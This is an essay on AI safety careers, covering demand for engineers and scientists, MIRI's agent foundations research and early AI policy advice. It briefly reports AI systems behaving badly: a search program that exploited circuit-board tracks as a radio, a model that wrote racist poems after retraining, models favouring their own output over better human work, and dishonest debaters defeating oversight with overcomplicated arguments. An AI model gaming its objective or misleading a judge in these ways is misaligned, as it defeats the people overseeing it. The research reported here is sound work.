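That March, 80,000 Hours moved technical safety research ahead of AI policy, and the only reason it gave was that demand for safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly over the previous few years. It called the ranking "sketchy" and said that a person's fit would usually matter more. The technical research path also included scientists and theorists, but the reason covered only engineers, so the new ranking didn't show whether demand had risen for mathematicians hoping to prove theorems about future systems.

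### When one more engineer helps

A simple invented model shows why a shortage of engineers raises their value, and how quickly that value can disappear. Suppose each project takes one scientist and three engineers for a year, and neither can do the other's job. Then

projects per year = the smaller of S and E ÷ 3

where S is the number of scientists and E the number of engineers. The table shows a field with ten scientists and different numbers of engineers.

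| Engineers | Projects per year | Gain from one more engineer | Gain from one more scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 1/3 of a project | none |
| 30 | 10 | none | none |
| 36 | 10 | none | 1 project |

Suppose a field has ten scientists and 18 engineers, and each project needs one scientist and three engineers. Four of the scientists have nobody to build their experiments, which is roughly the situation Jones described. An eleventh scientist would add nothing, however brilliant, while each new engineer would add a third of a project. If 18 more engineers arrived, six would have no project to work on. Another scientist would then add a whole project and another engineer would add nothing, even though nobody's ability had changed.

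On real teams, scientists also write code and engineers also design tests, so the value of another engineer declines gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. But it still declines, which is a problem for anyone who follows a ranking based on a shortage. A student who read the 2022 list and trained for three years would have entered the job market in 2025, along with everyone else who had followed the same advice.

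### What employers asked for in 2024 and 2025

For a MATS study of the talent needs of safety teams, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. They sorted safety researchers into three types.

Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many studies quickly and learn from each. Connectors link theory to experiments and develop new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do best at managing people and projects. These types don't match the two job titles exactly. Research engineering suits Iterators well, but many scientists are Iterators too. Connectors most clearly fit the role of a scientist who chooses the research questions.

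| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a backlog of experiments to run and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced Iterators to clear it, and they set a very high bar for software skill in virtually every role. Small organizations also wanted Iterators, because most of them existed to pursue one founder's vision and so already had their Connector. Once they approached 20 employees, they needed managers.

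Hardly anyone wanted to hire more Connectors, except experienced ones with a record of good ideas. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas." Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. As in the invented model, the field in 2024 still had more people who wanted to choose questions than people who could run the experiments. This supports what Jones wrote in 2021, with evidence from a wider range of employers.

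The study gives the order of priorities but not how many interviewees held each view or how many jobs were open. It also does not show how demand was likely to change, because the interviewees' predictions conflicted.

In its late-2025 interviews, MATS again found a strong preference for Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the everyday running of experiments. They described "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. When a reader asked how the 2024 findings had held up, the report's author replied that the three types still seemed sound but the emphasis was shifting. He wrote that the companies still wanted Iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace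 those skills in a few years. They were starting to look for people who combined the Connector and Iterator types, or at least for Iterators with exceptional taste.

The two rounds agree on whom employers are trying to hire today, which employers know firsthand. Employers' expectations of what they will need in two years are a different kind of evidence, because they depend on a forecast about AI.

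Demand for Amplifiers also grew. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, who helped write the 2024 study, said recruiting them was an easy way to build the field.

### How AI-written code changes the two jobs

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In the late-2025 interviews, some teams there already said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested it on every practical task its writers could think of and placed it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

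In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the speed-up from a newer AI model on one typical research engineering task. Participants in this pilot study had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger. The task also had a clear measure of success, the script's running time.

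If the same speed-up applied to everything engineers do, the 18 engineers in the invented model would do the work of about 32. They could support 10.8 projects a year, but the field has only ten scientists, so one more engineer would add nothing, while one more scientist would add 0.8 of a project. On these figures, a better coding model moves the shortage from engineers to scientists even if nobody is hired or trained. But this result depends on projects staying the same size. If teams used the faster engineering to attempt experiments that take five engineers' worth of work instead of three, they could run only about 6.5 projects a year, and engineers would be in short supply again.

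Whether scientists become the scarcer group also depends on how well AI does their part of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this on its own jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an average score of 65% for the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

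Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six newer models that took the test in November met the employee standard on any task. The faults in their research roughly correspond to the parts of an experiment that the scientist usually handles. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a team can't safely rely on a model to judge another model's work.

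The test is a limited guide to safety research, partly because Epoch mostly analyzes data and writes about it, and doesn't train large models. More importantly, the scores are rising fast. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 later averaged about 82%. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, the best score rose by about 17 points within weeks. An advantage in choosing questions and judging results is real today, but relying on it for a ten-year career plan is risky.

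Not everyone agrees that engineering is losing value in the meantime. Rohin Shah, who heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas and that the hard part was implementing them. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and relatively fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. He said this meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research.

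Shah's reason was that a safety fix can unexpectedly damage other things a product must do well. A Gemini model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, so the team can make only a few changes at a time. For each change, the engineer has to foresee side effects, build tests that catch them and persuade busy colleagues that the change is harmless. Faster coding helps with the tests but much less with the other two tasks.

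Benjamin Todd gave a more general reason for caution in his 2026 conversation with Qureshi. He said that when machines take over part of a job, wages and employment in that job often rise at first, though he considered the long run uncertain. Some employers are willing to pay for engineers who can organize the new tools. In the summer of 2026, the *Opportunities Board* on effectivealtruism.org listed an engineering job in Berkeley, "Automation Lead", which paid $200,000 to $600,000 a year to speed up technical research with AI. A single advertisement is weak evidence about the wider market.

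The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MATS's interviewees expected carrying out well-defined tasks to become less valuable, and Shah wanted engineers who can judge what a change will do to a complicated system. On either view, a junior engineer who mainly turns other people's specifications into code is in a weak position. Junior scientists are not much safer. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was the automated research intern he had been waiting for.

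Deciding whether to do a PhD is therefore harder than it was in 2018. A doctorate trains people to choose and judge their own research, which is what employers expect to value most. But a student who starts in 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, and many people at the AI companies think AI might be doing AI research on its own before then. In 2023, 80,000 Hours could answer that a student can always drop out. That is still true, but a student who might leave early would now do better in a program where students run their own studies from the first year than in one that begins with long preparation. Someone who already has an engineering job can get some of the same practice much sooner by designing and interpreting a few experiments there.

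## Theoretical research on agent foundations

Agent foundations is the best-known kind of technical safety research done without experiments. It is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an ideal agent. Its researchers hope to give engineers the concepts to explain exactly why a powerful system will stay safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set the field's agenda and was its main employer until 2024. By then, most career advice had shifted toward experimental research.

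### An agent that is part of its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the field's central difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his mind, so he can compare every sequence of button presses and pick the best. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a full model of it, and she has to reason about her own choice as part of it. Every real robot or program is in Emmy's position, but the leading theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

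The "five-and-ten problem" shows what can go wrong. A program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code, which contains this rule:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of what each choice would bring.
2. If a proof shows that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The rule is less harmless than it looks, as this statement, P, illustrates: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

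Suppose the program finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10 and, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and if the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

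More thinking doesn't help, because the long search causes the mistake. Probabilities don't help either, because to work out what it would probably get by taking the $10, the program has to divide by the probability that it takes the $10. If that probability is zero, the program has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly, since the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and takes the $10 only by default. But if the program treats both bills alike, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. They lacked a satisfactory definition of "if I took the $10" for a program that can prove it won't.

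### Facts that nobody has worked out yet

A second problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact is implied by every truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally sure of both.

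*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution based on an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share prices are the reasoner's probabilities. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" sell for 30 cents, whichever digit is chosen. A trader who sells one share for each of 1,000 digits collects $300 and pays out about $100, because about a tenth of the digits are 7s. The trader could continue forever and make unlimited profit.

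Garrabrant and colleagues require prices that can't be exploited in this way by any trader who risks a limited amount and uses a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. The price of a distant digit must then settle near 10 cents. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement and proved that many other features of good reasoning follow from the requirement.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of research on this kind of uncertainty. The algorithm's inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees apply mainly in the very long run. It was real progress on an old question, but engineers couldn't build anything with it.

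### Why MIRI wanted theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

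*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues for doing this work before anyone builds powerful AI. It claims that testing could never be enough, because a capable system may find plans its designers didn't imagine. In one experiment, researchers set a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found that trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers considered relevant.

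To be confident in a system outside the laboratory, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact description of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why the system would solve it. Researchers cannot give the explanation until the system exists, but they can work on the description in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible line of moves and works backward from the results. No computer could search every line, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice has often come before theory, but they thought that order was too dangerous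 where mistakes can cost lives.

The chess example shows that a theory of ideal play can help, but it doesn't show that people will build machines that resemble the ideal agents in MIRI's theory. An early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could work out a useful theory of safety before the technology existed, and thought the two would have to develop together.

MIRI partly hedged against this when it announced, in *New paper* (2016), that about half of its research time would go to a second agenda, on machine learning systems. In July 2016, it named the original agenda "Agent Foundations" to tell the two apart, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

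### How the advice moved toward experiments

For years 80,000 Hours listed MIRI, along with company and university labs, as a place to do technical safety research, and noted that MIRI's agenda was unconventional. The machine learning doctorate that 80,000 Hours usually recommended prepares people better for those labs than for MIRI's mathematical work. After GPT-3 came out, safety researchers had something to experiment on, and employers began asking for engineers.

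In November 2020 Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scores ten areas to help students and researchers choose among them. He called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows four of the areas.

| Area | Helpfulness in preventing extinction-level harm | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
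|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |

Critch gave the theory a score of 3 for helpfulness, although he called it key to the foundations of AI safety. He also gave it the highest educational value of all ten areas, because it most helps people question faulty assumptions. To show why precision matters, he considered an AI operation that people carry out a million times. For even a 55% chance that none of these operations causes a catastrophe, each must be about 99.99994% safe. But he thought people could also misuse a better understanding of agents, for example to manipulate the public or to build a superhuman decision-maker with bad aims. An arbitrary contribution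 might therefore do little good, while one aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. He recommended applying the theory to fields such as interpretability and accountability.

A month later MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, saying that a major project had "largely failed". This project, which was mostly secret and had begun in 2017, was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations. It aimed to find a new way to build AI that didn't depend on standard machine learning. Soares wasn't sure whether it failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The same report described new public work on agent foundations, including a framework by Scott Garrabrant for cases where the line between an agent and its environment isn't fixed.

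When 80,000 Hours reviewed technical safety research again in 2023, it described theory as a smaller branch of the path. Theorists look for properties that would make an algorithm safe, then try to design algorithms with those properties or ways to check for them. 80,000 Hours said theoretical jobs were especially scarce for contributors. Among nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center was the main one offering such jobs, and most of the other jobs were probably in universities.

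In 2023, MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its January 2024 strategy update explained that it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term would be research, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory for safety standards.

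Her view did not prevail. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough.

### Four reasons for the decline

People most often cite slow progress as the reason against this path, but progress is hard to assess. The problems are old, and partial solutions such as logical induction count as mathematical successes even if engineers can't use them. In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI also kept much of its work secret, so outsiders can't check how much it achieved.

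A shortage of jobs and mentors would put off many newcomers even if the research were going well. In 2020 Critch guessed that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, which employed only a few people on it. When those people left, no institution took MIRI's place. According to a comment on MIRI's newsletter, a group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had opened an account for small monthly donations. A beginner seeking grants would have had to compete with Demski, one of the field's best-known researchers.

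Short timelines count against any research that takes decades. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until human-level general AI. But time pressure can't fully explain MIRI's decision, because MIRI was campaigning for an international halt to AI development, which would give theorists more time. A commenter on the newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't support the research that such a halt was supposed to make possible. A MIRI staff member replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but added a personal view that the research did more good than harm.

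The theory also fits current AI poorly. The program in the five-and-ten problem reasons by proof and follows a rule that someone wrote, whereas a language model is a vast set of numbers adjusted by training, with no decision rule written by anyone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". It also criticized the practical researchers, arguing that some were developing methods that would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

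These reasons call for different remedies. Money can create jobs, and halting AI development would give researchers more time, but neither would help if the theory describes the wrong kind of machine.

### The case for continuing

People who still do this work reply that current models may be a poor guide to the systems they fear. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that good results from experiments on today's models don't refute the older theoretical warnings, because the experiments and the warnings are about different things. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that the generally pleasant behavior of Anthropic's Claude is some evidence about current language models, but argues that future systems will differ, partly because they will rely more on reinforcement learning, which it considers less safe than the first stage of training.

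Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave 80,000 Hours an example from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models generalize better to new situations. Irving thought this was probably true but not reliable enough to depend on.

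The example shows that good behavior can fail to carry over from one task to another, and nobody can yet observe whether it carries over to superintelligence. This lack of evidence is also a problem for theorists, who have little to check their ideal agents against if current models reveal little about future ones.

Some of the continuing work deals with systems that grow more capable. Demski studies "tiling", the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep properties that matter for safety. He treats this as a problem of when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alex Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses about the world may not include the true one. Emmy is in that position because her mind is too small to hold a complete description of the world. Research on the theory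 continued outside MIRI, according to a mid-2024 report from the Israeli nonprofit ALTER.

John Wentworth studies whether very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Researchers can partly test this by comparing what existing networks learn, so the complaint about poor fit applies less to his work. *My research agenda in agent foundations* addresses another question that could become practical, which is how to tell whether a trained system contains an agent.

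Demski also thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed its research significantly, because researchers who don't publish get less criticism and fewer suggestions. He planned to work more openly after leaving. If he is right, the same people could achieve more in public than one would expect from MIRI's record.

Neglect is the other argument for joining the field. A rough way to account for it is to multiply Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect, though Critch didn't do this. For 2020, agent foundations gets 3 × 8 = 24 and interpretability gets 8 × 6 = 48. With his forecasts for 2030, agent foundations gets 3 × 7 = 21 and interpretability only 8 × 2 = 16, because he expected many people to enter it. The 2030 figures therefore favor agent foundations for someone equally good at both. But part of the neglect is a shortage of salaries and mentors, which also limits what a new researcher can achieve.

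### New money for theory

Funders have since put large sums into theoretical safety research, but very little of the money is clearly for agent foundations. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program called Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for pure theory worth up to £3.5 million in its first year, shared among 10 to 16 awards. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that another part of the program supports nine teams developing methods for specific safety-critical uses.

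The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, which later grew to £27 million. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that over 800 applicants competed for 60 grants in the first round. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI under control, and a Stanford group that wants to make the results of training more predictable. The institute doesn't say what share of the money goes to theory, but the projects it describes deal with systems that people are building now rather than the logic of ideal agents.

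The largest commitment came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, which Irving had cofounded the month before. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that the base grant is $108 million and that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The base grant is more than 14 times what MIRI spent in 2020, but it also has to pay for experiments, engineers, computing and some grants to other groups. Resolution hasn't published a split between theory and experiments.

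In its launch announcement, Resolution said it was considering five research areas, including scalable oversight, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and game theory, where it listed agent foundations as a topic. It hopes to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a training method's risk of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but it wants to bring actual training closer to the conditions under which the proofs hold.

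One of Irving's examples shows how this kind of theory differs from MIRI's. Some researchers hope that having two AI systems debate a question could help a human judge find the truth. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with people who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found they could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the mistake. Theorists can easily describe this failure mathematically but still don't have a good solution, which would matter for training methods that companies plan to use. Because an experiment revealed the problem first, the example supports Resolution's mix of theory and experiments more than it supports theory alone.

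### What theorem-proving AI changes

Resolution's founders thought 2026 was the right time to start because AI had begun to do research-level mathematics. Their example was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which AI had recently helped to disprove. They also think theory makes it safer to automate research, because an AI can produce thousands of plausible results and a proof filters out the bad ones better than another experiment would.

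Faster proofs weaken the argument from short timelines, but only for the part of the work that involves proving theorems. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory needs 15 years of proving theorems and 5 years of finding the right definitions. If AI makes the proofs ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 years to 6.5. Even if the proofs took no time, finding the definitions would still take 5 years. MIRI's researchers expected human-level AI around 2032, so faster proofs could make the difference in finishing the theory in time, but only if people find the definitions quickly.

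Agent foundations probably gains less from this than other kinds of theory. In the five-and-ten problem, the program goes wrong because it finds a valid proof, so researchers need a better definition of choice. Resolution's founders suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and said that models still had less of this judgment than the best human researchers. They also warned that mistakes in work that depends on judgment can be very hard to catch.

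Soares and Fallenstein saw part of this problem in 2014. They expected AI to take over much of computer science but thought it risky to hand over a task before people understood exactly what they were asking for. For example, they doubted that anyone could have asked a machine to find good ways to revise beliefs before people understood probability. If they were right, better theorem provers make people who can state the questions more valuable and people who mainly solve problems stated by others less valuable.

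It is still hard for a beginner to become one of those people. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff by 2028, with pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, but it doesn't plan to hire researchers who need much mentoring. It acknowledged that it might make things worse for beginners by hiring the experienced people who could have taught them elsewhere. A mathematics graduate who wants to do this work will probably have to start at a university, with a supervisor whose field is close to the theory.

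## AI policy careers from 2017 to 2022

In 2018, 80,000 Hours listed AI policy and strategy first among its ten priority paths, ahead of technical safety research, although only a few organizations then paid anyone to work on advanced AI policy. It warned readers that all ten paths were "extremely competitive". It had made its case for AI policy careers a year earlier, in a guide by an Oxford researcher.

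Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) called policy "just as important" as technical research and more neglected. Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects.

Brundage worried mainly about competition. Even if technical researchers found a way to build powerful AI safely, a company or country that feared losing a race could skip the safety measures if they slowed it down. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that researchers had paid less attention to this problem than to the safety measures themselves. One remedy he sketched was a deal among developers that would require anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power to accept safety monitoring. He had not worked it out in detail.

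Brundage wanted people to start early because governments might need years to put a solution in place, some questions are easier to settle before many people have a stake in the answer, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance in AI.

Advisers used rough headcounts to argue that AI policy was neglected. 80,000 Hours estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and only a handful on AI policy or strategy with a long-term view. If a handful means five, one more person would have enlarged the policy field by 20%, compared with 2% to 5% for the technical field.

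Many more people worked on AI policy in a broader sense, including rules for drones and driverless cars. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. How neglected that work was depends on how much of the rest would also help with those systems, and Brundage thought some of the same policies might apply to both kinds of system.

A field can also have few people because there is little for them to do. Even after later updates, Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list of places for long-term policy research had only eight entries, three of them labs at AI companies. He told Wiblin that the field didn't yet have "anything super actionable". But he remembered that students had worried about finding jobs in technical safety a few years before, and that the jobs had then appeared.

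### Too few proposals to promote

Carrick Flynn, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), was more discouraging. Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute, expected most people interested in the field, even very talented ones, to find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. Nobody knew, for example, whether a government should found a national AI laboratory or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. Flynn wanted to hold back most proposals until the overall strategy was clearer, because laws are hard to reverse and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

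Flynn thought the field most needed people who could do what he called "disentanglement research", which meant turning vague, tangled questions into ones that other researchers can study. His model was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Flynn had tried this work himself and failed, and he knew of no way to recognize the talent except by a record of success. He told everyone else to build skills and seek influential positions, especially in the US government, so that they could act quickly once the strategy was clear.

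Several readers objected to waiting. One, a Washington policy insider, predicted that AI would not stay neglected for long and that governments would adopt less considered policies if careful researchers held back. The first people to explain AI to lawmakers could also present it as a safety problem before others presented it as a military advantage.

Another reader, who knew the medical establishment, doubted that clever outsiders could plan a strategy for institutions they had never worked in. The reader thought that ten bright people theorizing about the medical establishment would produce ideas that an insider could refute in minutes. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, made the related argument that researchers should study how governments actually make policy.

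Flynn later marked his post as no longer endorsed. But in practice, he and his critics gave newcomers much the same advice, which was to get into government or another relevant institution early.

### The 2019 case for working in Washington

80,000 Hours expanded this advice into a detailed case focused on the US government in *Working in US AI policy* (2019). According to the article's original summary, 80,000 Hours had spoken to three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers to government, as well as AI researchers and experts at foundations. It also hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to help people enter these careers. The staff revised the article in July 2023, so some of the figures supporting its argument date from after 2019.

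The staff expected the US government to shape advanced AI because it can tax, regulate and fund the companies that build it, and because its military relies on a technological lead. Yet the government was short of people who understood AI. A career in AI policy also had a good fallback, since someone who never got to work on AI could still use a government career to reduce the risk of pandemics or of war between great powers.

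80,000 Hours estimated how much one official could matter by dividing the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, about $1.7 trillion, by the number of people at each level. This gives $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $425 million for each of the roughly 4,000 political appointees. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the method counts the same money several times, since it assigns it both to an appointee and to the staff below. It also thought that some of the most important work on AI, such as negotiating an agreement not to cut corners on safety, would involve little spending.

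Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could name a large positive effect they had had, more often from stopping a harmful policy than from starting a good one. Its staff couldn't check these stories, and people who have risen in government are more likely than others to have such stories.

Ambitious entrants seemed to have a reasonable chance of reaching a senior government position. Using a very simple model, 80,000 Hours calculated that the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service. Nobody spends a whole career there, so more than 6% of employees must reach it at some point. If those who reach it stay for a third of their careers, for example, then 18% of employees reach it.

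80,000 Hours then estimated how many people should enter the path. It guessed that at least 20 senior offices would deal with advanced AI and that each should have someone who understood the technology. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, filling 20 posts takes 200 entrants, or 400 if the chance is 5%. 80,000 Hours expected early entrants to do more good than later ones, because each extra expert adds less, but it thought the field was far from full.

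On the same figures, 180 of the 200 would never reach the posts that justify the path. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and expected the median entrant to have little social impact. To do a great deal of good, an entrant would have to be in a position to influence a decision that affected the long-term course of AI, and know which outcome to support. Cooperation between competing companies and countries would also have to be possible, but not so easy that it would happen anyway.

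If, for example, each of these four conditions had an independent 30% chance of being true, all four would be true about 0.8% of the time. Success would then have to do more than 120 times as much good as a safe alternative to justify the gamble. If each condition had a 50% chance, all four would be true about 6% of the time, and success would have to do only about 16 times as much good. Whether this career looks better than a safer one can therefore depend on a reader's guesses about the four conditions, and nobody has the data to correct those guesses.

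80,000 Hours was also cautious because it didn't know whether concern about the long term would lead someone to make better decisions than an ordinary talented official. It also recommended that people who could get a policy job at a leading AI company take that job first, because the companies had more influence over AI at the time and fewer senior staff to share it. It repeated the general warning in February 2026 in advice titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter*.

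### Preparing before anyone knows the right policy

Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *AI Governance* (2020) how research could be useful even if nobody yet knew which policies to recommend. He started from the decisions that will matter in the end, which a company head, a general or a diplomat might make. In his view, research is valuable if it helps those people decide well.

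Governance research is sometimes valuable because it produces a written answer, just as vaccine research is valuable because it produces a vaccine. But Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research came from other results: researchers learn about the subject, gain standing with decision-makers, and train junior people who go on to useful jobs.

Dafoe's example was the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried this in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that Wells could not have known, including the Soviet-American conflict over Eastern Europe and the technical steps in making a bomb. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the expertise of scientists such as Robert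 Oppenheimer. In Dafoe's account, General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and the American negotiator Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly.

Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that people who try to write one will be better prepared to improvise later. They will also need the trust of whoever is in power then. In another essay, published by GovAI (the Oxford center), he described much of this work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last.

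Such chances can be brief. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a month and a half after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Anyone who began to study surveillance law after the attacks would have had little time to influence the act. But preparation doesn't guarantee success. In 1946 expert advisers reached the people in power, and the attempt to control nuclear weapons still failed.

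Dafoe's account is also hard to test. If most of the field's value is in people and contacts, then a short list of papers, or even a decade without results, is only weak evidence against it. Dafoe had a stake in the question, since he ran a center that would benefit if funders agreed with him. He still wanted researchers to aim for good papers, and compared this to governments awarding science grants on merit even though they partly want to train people.

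### Think tanks and fellowships

Between 2018 and 2022, new organizations created jobs that people who followed this advice could apply for. Most of the organizations' funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

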